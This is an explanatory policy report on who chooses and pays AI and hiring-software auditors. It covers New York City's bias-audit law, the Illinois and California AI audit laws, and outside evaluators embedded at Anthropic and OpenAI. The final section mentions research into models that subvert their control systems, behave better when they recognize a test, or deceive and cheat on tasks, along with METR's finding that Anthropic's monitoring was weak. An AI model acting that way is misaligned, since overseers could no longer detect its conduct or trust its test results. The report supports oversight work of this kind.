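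Article 43 allows the Commission to extend notified-body assessment to hiring tools without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity is a serious obstacle at present, as the queues under the MDR suggest. An extension would also bring many more providers into a market where they choose their own notified body. The Commission could avoid that by assigning the notified bodies, as it will for systems under the AI Office, but the power to extend assessment does not by itself allow it to change who chooses.

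## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, requires outside audits of some hiring software, whereas companies that sell such software in Europe will assess it themselves under the AI Act. An employer may use a covered tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024) that no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

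### The impact ratio

The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. For each group, the auditor divides the number of applicants the tool advanced by the number who applied, which gives the group's selection rate. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group.

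The choice of data can change this result a great deal:

| Data | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer's applicants | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| The same applicants, pooled with those of other employers | 500 of 1,000 | 481 of 1,000 | 0.96 |
| This employer's applicants plus 40 of unknown sex, if all 40 were women the tool rejected | 50 of 100 | 40 of 140 | 0.57 |

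The city allows pooling. Auditors leave applicants of unknown sex or race out of the calculation but must report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found missing sex or race data in 83% of published audits. Under the extreme assumption in the table's last row, 70% of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed instead that the excluded applicants resembled the rest.

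The lowest ratio also depends on how the auditor groups people. In an official example in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a tool screens about 2,600 people. The lowest ratio is 0.98 when the auditor compares only men and women, 0.84 by race or ethnicity, and 0.79 for combinations of the two. The 0.79 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selects 7 out of 17. An auditor may omit the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the lowest remaining ratio would then be 0.81, for Black men. The exception has a sound statistical reason, since selecting one more of those 17 women would raise their ratio to 0.90, but it also means that the smallest groups often get no ratio.

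If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of women and 15% of men get interviews. The ratio for interviews is therefore 0.33, but the required calculation would still give 1.

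The law sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply and a rejected applicant could cite the figure in court. An auditor therefore can't sell a passing grade, but it can still please a client by choosing data that produce better numbers.

### Who hires the auditor

The employer is responsible for having an audit, but the software vendor may commission it. The city does not approve or list auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) pointed out that the law, then still a proposal, did not settle how an auditor would be selected and vetted. The final rules exclude as auditors anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone employed by the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a material financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest.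 The rules also don't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or ban the auditor from selling advice to that client, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for certifiers of AI management systems.

Several employers can rely on one audit of the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Each must have contributed its own data, unless it has never used the tool. Sharing an audit saves money. It also makes the vendor the auditor's most important client, because one vendor can bring in an audit that dozens of employers will use.

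Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which gave them 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to share some of the same results. The rules may well allow this, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell from shared results how the tool treated JetBlue's own applicants.

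### What auditors told researchers

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts in the first months of enforcement. Interviewees commonly complained about access to data. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the data and cite trade secrets or confidentiality agreements as reasons not to share it. One auditor called the vendor the only adversarial party in the process and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit needed.

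Auditors are not allowed to guess an applicant's sex or race, but interviewees said that some inferred it from names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split. One auditor said it would be "very easy" to pick rows of a client's data that gave excellent results, but denied doing so. Auditors may also leave out particular time periods if the published summary discloses this, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

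The interviewees disagreed about what an independent auditor is. Some saw no conflict in advising the companies they audited. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and declined to call themselves auditors because they sold advice. Two said advisory work paid better than audits. Another department of the employer conducted some early audits, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against employment ties.

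The published audits suggest that nobody was checking the auditors' work. By the city's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors had chosen the comparison group differently. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for that data. Some auditors used randomly generated scores. Random scores favor no group except by chance, so an audit based on them doesn't measure how the tool treats real applicants.

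### What a missing audit means

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students may also have missed some documents, since a follow-up survey of employers found two more reports.

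The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30% and a recruiter's impression 35% may need no audit, while a competitor that reverses the weights needs one. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, explains that companies fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. State lawmakers have proposed bills to close this gap.

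Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. (Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that claims an exemption for its hiring tool must at least register the tool.) An employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool, or may have correctly judged that its tool is exempt. It may also be breaking the law because it has never heard of the law, is using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or has an audit it prefers to hide. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

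This ambiguity was foreseeable. In January 2023, civil society groups asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use that condition to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city kept it.

Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Unraveling fails here because there is an innocent explanation for not posting an audit, so an employer with a bad result loses little by withholding it.

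The audits that employers publish may therefore be unusually favorable. Auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would break the four-fifths rule, but only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This figure is higher mostly because it is a share of audits rather than of ratios, and a full audit has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. For the same reason, the 53% does not mean that half of the tools discriminate.

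### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which a rejected applicant is unlikely to know. Gerchick and colleagues, who published in June 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while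 the department had found one. The violations were only potential because the Comptroller was also unsure what the law covered. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

The department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI, one of the largest sellers of these audits, expects stricter enforcement and would profit from it.

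The city showed signs of a tougher approach in 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. It is not yet clear how much of that effort will go to hiring software. The City Council also held a hearing in October on ten AI bills. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the package would burden businesses without matching benefits for consumers (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

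### Avoiding the audit

An employer can compare the price of an audit with the expected fine for skipping it. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a full year. If the employer has a 1% chance of paying that maximum, the expected fine is $5,475, and a lenient auditor would have to charge less than that to win its business. The actual expected fine is probably lower, because the employer could argue that its tool was exempt, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

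Publishing audit results also creates a legal risk that employers avoid by skipping the audit. A ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is less risky than publishing a poor result. Even an honest auditor with low fees can't remove that risk for a client whose tool performs badly.

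Some demand for audits remains. The law does not require vendors to have an audit, but they can use one to reassure customers, and 5 of the 19 audit reports that Groves and colleagues found early on came from vendors. Other employers responded by giving up the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes the same reaction. Whether this leaves applicants better off is unknown, because no law requires employers to measure the bias of the human recruiters who take over.

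Demand for GDPR certificates is weak because companies can lawfully do without one. Local Law 144 was meant to avoid that problem by making the audit compulsory, but for an employer that can exempt itself without telling anyone, the audit is nearly as optional as a GDPR certificate. Changing who chose and paid the auditors worked in Gujarat partly because plants risked closure if they skipped the audit. The same reform in New York would improve the few audits that employers buy, but it would give most employers no more reason to buy one.

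## Illinois and California laws on independent AI audits

New York City's employers can decide that they need no audit. Illinois's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, gives developers less discretion because it applies above fixed thresholds of computing power and revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. In September, California enacted two laws on who may audit AI, but neither requires companies to have an audit.

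### The yearly audit in Illinois

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must also have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing power would not be covered. From January 2027, covered developers must file a disclosure statement each year, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed.

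From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

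The first audits are due under the same timetable, although a company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and related disclosures, and writes a signed report that must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied
- describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate
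- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- disclose the audit's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer sets its own limits. Suppose its framework calls for extra safeguards once a model completes 60% of a set of hacking exercises. The auditor should report a developer that skipped the exercises or ignored a score of 70%, but has no duty to judge whether the limit should have been 30%. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has the same weakness, although in Illinois the framework is public, so outsiders can at least criticize the limit.

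The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions could leave the auditor with few records that others could use to check its work later.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the audit provisions give them no right to see the full report.

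Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. An honest auditor who finds a material deviation from the framework may therefore give the state evidence against the client paying for the audit. Even the maximum is a small fine for these companies, at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any single violation, so many may worry more about the publicity.

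### Registration and designation in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a special status for auditors with proven expertise, while AB 1405 regulates a wider group. They take effect in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| By 1 January 2028 | The state's Government Operations Agency publishes the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) |
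| At least 12 months after designation | An IVO submits its first annual report |
| By 1 January 2029 | The agency opens a registry of AI auditors |
| From 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" |

An IVO is an auditor that the agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must demonstrate their competence and submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must also consider how applicants manage conflicts of interest, and set out procedures for suspending or ending a designation. There is no deadline for designating the first IVO.

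The state will not prescribe a single test, so two IVOs could assess the same model by different methods, and a developer could hire the one whose methods suited it. The agency can limit this by rejecting weak methods, but it will need considerable expertise to recognize them. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

California's SB 813 states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. The "new audit requirements" mentioned in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) apply to auditors.

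CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of the safety framework that California already requires from frontier developers would probably count. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not test compliance with state law, so it probably would not count, and an unregistered firm could continue to sell one.

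To register, an auditor pays a fee and tells the agency about its services, its accreditations and the standards it applies. It does not have to pass an examination. The state must publish a disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, and some buyers will mistake the number for an endorsement.

AB 1405 also sets rules on independence:

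- An auditor may not audit a client if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. A reasonable audit fee does not by itself count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
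- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit. An earlier version also banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards, but now an auditor who hopes to join the client only has to wait until the audit is over.

Licensed accountants must also register, but California's law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards, including the AICPA standards that already govern SOC 2 reports. The exemption avoids duplication, but it makes California depend on the accounting profession's own supervision, which reviews firms only every few years.

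Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can refer the auditor to the attorney general and, after giving the auditor a chance to respond or correct the problem, remove it from the registry. The state accountancy board handles violations by accountants. The agency must keep misconduct reports for ten years after an auditor leaves the registry, but it has no duty to publish them.

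Such a system depends on people outside the audit noticing something wrong, as New York City's enforcement did. That will be difficult in California because the auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. The auditor's own employees may be the best source of complaints.

The agency estimated that administering the 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors split even the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which could keep small firms out. The final law differs from that version, so its costs may differ too.

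### The legal shield California dropped

SB 813 was originally a very different bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzed a March 2025 version under which the attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Certification would have been a defense against any claim that an AI product had caused injury or property damage, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

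The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not win damages from the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for business could cause "a race to the bottom".

Lawmakers reduced the legal protection for developers of certified products in steps. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut. A later version removed the presumption and created a state commission to designate IVOs, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. The final law has neither the presumption nor the commission, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm.

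The size of the reward determines how much a lenient certificate is worth. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $5 million a year. A certificate that protected it from all such damages would be worth up to $5 million a year. If an audit serves only as evidence and reduces expected damages by 5%, it is worth $250,000 a year.

Suppose a certifier earns $1 million in profit a year. With the 5% chance of detection and discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the honesty condition holds as long as the certifier would gain no more than $450,000 by being dishonest. The developer could profitably offer far more than that for a certificate that serves as a shield, but not for one that serves only as evidence. The 5% reduction is a guess, but a complete shield is always worth more than evidence that a court can discount.

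A shield would also have made false passes harder to detect, because lawsuits are one way of exposing them. And it would have appealed most to the developers that expected to cause the most damage, another case of adverse selection.

Removing the reward has a cost, however. Like GDPR certificates, voluntary audits in California offer companies little in return. Illinois makes its audit compulsory.

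### Other states and Congress

Other lawmakers have taken up the IVO model. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists Virginia's study as law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the federal draft and quotes a letter about Ohio and Connecticut from the technology trade association TechNet.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | HB 797: a legislative commission studies whether a framework for IVOs is feasible | Law, but it orders only a study |
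| Connecticut | SB 5: a pilot program | Among the frameworks that states were pursuing in July 2026, according to TechNet |
| Ohio | HB 628: an IVO framework | A proposal in July 2026 |
| United States | Great American AI Act: a federal center licenses IVOs, which audit large frontier developers twice a year | A discussion draft from June 2026, not law |
| New York | Safety, transparency and reporting duties for large developers | Law, with no equivalent of the Illinois audit |

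The federal draft would go further than Illinois's law. IVOs would assess whether a developer's framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it. The center would receive their results and could discipline IVOs that broke the rules. If Congress passed something similar, Illinois could let developers satisfy its law by complying with the federal one, but only if the federal audits were at least as strict.

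### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Developers choose their own auditor in both states. Illinois requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, but no public body has to approve the auditor. A developer has no duty to disclose that it dismissed an earlier auditor. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, so a developer that expected a bad report might end the contract early and hire someone else. The EU's rules for medical devices deal with this by requiring manufacturers to disclose withdrawn applications.

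The developer also pays the auditor. Illinois bans the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results, and bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other. California has a similar ban on result-dependent pay for IVOs. AB 1405 has no explicit ban for other auditors, although its general independence rule might cover such pay.

These bans prevent the crudest arrangement, in which the auditor is paid only if it approves the client. But an auditor with a fixed fee still has a reason to please the developer, because the developer decides whether to hire it again. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million in profit from each yearly audit, and the developer rehires it 90% of the time after a favorable report but only 50% of the time after an unfavorable one. A favorable report then adds $360,000, in today's money, to the auditor's expected profit next year. Counting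 all later years, it adds about $1.9 million, if the auditor reports favorably from then on and never regains a client it has lost.

Neither state limits how many years an auditor can keep the same client, or how much of its income can come from one client. Dependence on one client is a particular risk in Illinois, where few companies are likely to meet both thresholds. Under the simplified model of capture, a specialist auditor with four equally profitable clients would have a financial reason to honestly fail one of them only if a false report had more than a 25% chance of ruining the auditor.

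California supervises auditors better, since it can remove them from the registry or end an IVO's designation. Illinois has better disclosure because its audit reports will be public, unlike SOC 2 reports, so outsiders can compare one auditor's reports on several developers. Anyone can also look for the report of a developer on the state's list, which will make a skipped audit easier to spot there than among employers in New York City. An ideal law would combine these features and require repeat audits by someone other than the original auditor, which neither state does.

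The Illinois Act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor that signs a false report mainly risks its reputation and future business. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves existing rights intact. In California, an auditor can lose its registration and with it the right to sell covered audits, which would most hurt firms that specialize in them.

### Arguments for and against

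Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told lawmakers in 2025 that only a handful of bodies, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. The bill's academic and civil-society supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulators, but that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date and still answer to government. In 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI.

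*BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) announced the support of a firm that already sells bias audits in New York City. Fathom and BABL AI might both gain from a larger audit market, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely but does not make their arguments wrong.

Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and both California bills. In 2024, Anthropic argued that government, industry and academia should develop testing rules gradually. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk, and powers to block unsafe models. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish their own reviews, and that government or pooled funding keep them financially independent of any one developer. The Illinois and California laws contain none of these measures.

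Business groups mostly opposed the California bills. The Business Software Alliance's letter to a state senator, *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), set out the software industry's opposition. The Alliance had earlier raised concerns that AI auditing was still developing and audits were expensive, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations called the field "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed professional standards and consequences for misconduct.

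This objection is stronger against Illinois than against California. Even a weak registry is a reasonable first step in building a profession. But from 2028 Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and hardly any exist for frontier AI safety. Early auditors will have to devise much of their own method, which gives developers more scope to choose an auditor whose method suits them.

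The Chamber also objected in 2026 that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The final version of SB 813 dropped both the commission and the plan for the state to write its own safety standards. TechNet complained that states would adopt different, possibly conflicting best practices. That remains a risk, although California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

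### What the companies' support means

Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* highlighted the companies' endorsement in its headline. Some suspicion is reasonable, since a company might prefer a mild law now to a harsher one later. Illinois lawmakers also amended their bill in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the contents of audits, which should make the audits better. They also clarified the protection of proprietary information, which may make the audits harder for outsiders to assess.

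A company's support for a law suggests the law is weak only if the company would have opposed a stricter one. Anthropic publicly asked for stricter rules than either state adopted. That makes its support somewhat less suspicious, but a company can safely call for rules it doesn't expect to pass. Large companies sometimes welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford, but this explains little in Illinois, where developers with revenue of $500 million or less need no audit. A simpler explanation is that the laws require little of these companies. California's laws don't require them to be audited, and both companies already have voluntary agreements with outside evaluators.

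No auditor has yet issued a report under either state's law, so none of this amounts to certifier capture. The reports that Illinois developers must publish from 2028 will provide better evidence. If auditors who record material deviations tend to lose their clients the following year, letting developers choose their auditors is undermining the audits.

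## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices in 2026, well before the first compulsory audits in Illinois. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to its employees'. OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

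Previously, outsiders mostly tested finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

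### Capture through access

These evaluators don't issue certificates. There is no agreed level of risk that separates a pass from a fail, so they publish their judgments and reasons. Few organizations have the skills for this work, which makes it harder for a developer to shop around than it was for factories in Gujarat.

The developer decides whether an evaluator gets in, what it sees and whom it meets. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore depends on the developer, because without access it can't do the work that its donors fund and its staff joined to do. An evaluator that believes its presence makes AI safer has a sincere reason to soften a report that might end its access.

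Developers' control over access can also make evaluations more lenient without any evaluator changing its judgment. Suppose half of evaluators are strict and half lenient, and each year developers renew access for 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, only 23% of the remaining evaluators are strict, although every one has reported honestly.

Control over interviews has a similar effect. If 5 of 100 relevant employees know about a problem, an evaluator who interviews 15 at random has a 56% chance of meeting at least one of them. A developer that chooses the 15 can reduce that chance to zero. It might do so unintentionally, by putting forward the people who know the official safety case best.

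### What each evaluator may examine

Six METR employees have laptops, desks and internal tools at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

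OpenAI gave each of its evaluators a particular subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert the systems that keep them under control, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.
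- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

The terms also differ, and some of them are unclear.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff |
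| Payment | None from Anthropic for an assessment published in November; free use of its models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs; unclear for the others |
| Veto | None | Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information; Apollo Research and Transluce may explain how redactions affect their conclusions |
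| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can request one |
| Early termination | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (Syzov, 2026). METR may publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

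Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on one important point, because a bank can't send its examiners away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the November agreements fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce wrote in *Announcing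 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Apollo Research's terms show how a company can control evidence without vetoing a report. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They also can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an employee's casual remark may be wrong, but an employee who knows about a problem may not want to raise it through the company. If OpenAI declines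 to confirm something, Apollo Research can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal models, the subject that Apollo Research considers most urgent, so the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full findings, and it has the authority over the company to act on them.

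Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Publishing refusals is a useful protection against capture through access. By contrast, the public usually doesn't learn about a refused audit in New York City or a failed ISO audit.

### Money and personal ties

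Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment that ended in October, but used free credit for running Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze data. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research, METR or Goodfire for the new work.

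Goodfire is the least like an independent auditor. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the prospect of a sale that large would matter far more to its owners than any evaluation fee.

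Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part at Anthropic. The operational part is harder to meet for evaluators who need the company's permission to do their work and who use its laptops and offices.

Personal ties are another risk. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if accountants' independence rules applied to it. Audit teams at supplier factories recorded slightly fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before. Friendship could have a larger effect than one earlier visit, but nobody has measured that effect among AI evaluators.

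### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is a good test of independence because Anthropic could have suppressed it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked under earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the review, and they took all their evidence from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback.

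The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. This makes the finding much less reassuring, since models will become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

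Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and these led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but they could not check it against the withheld examples.

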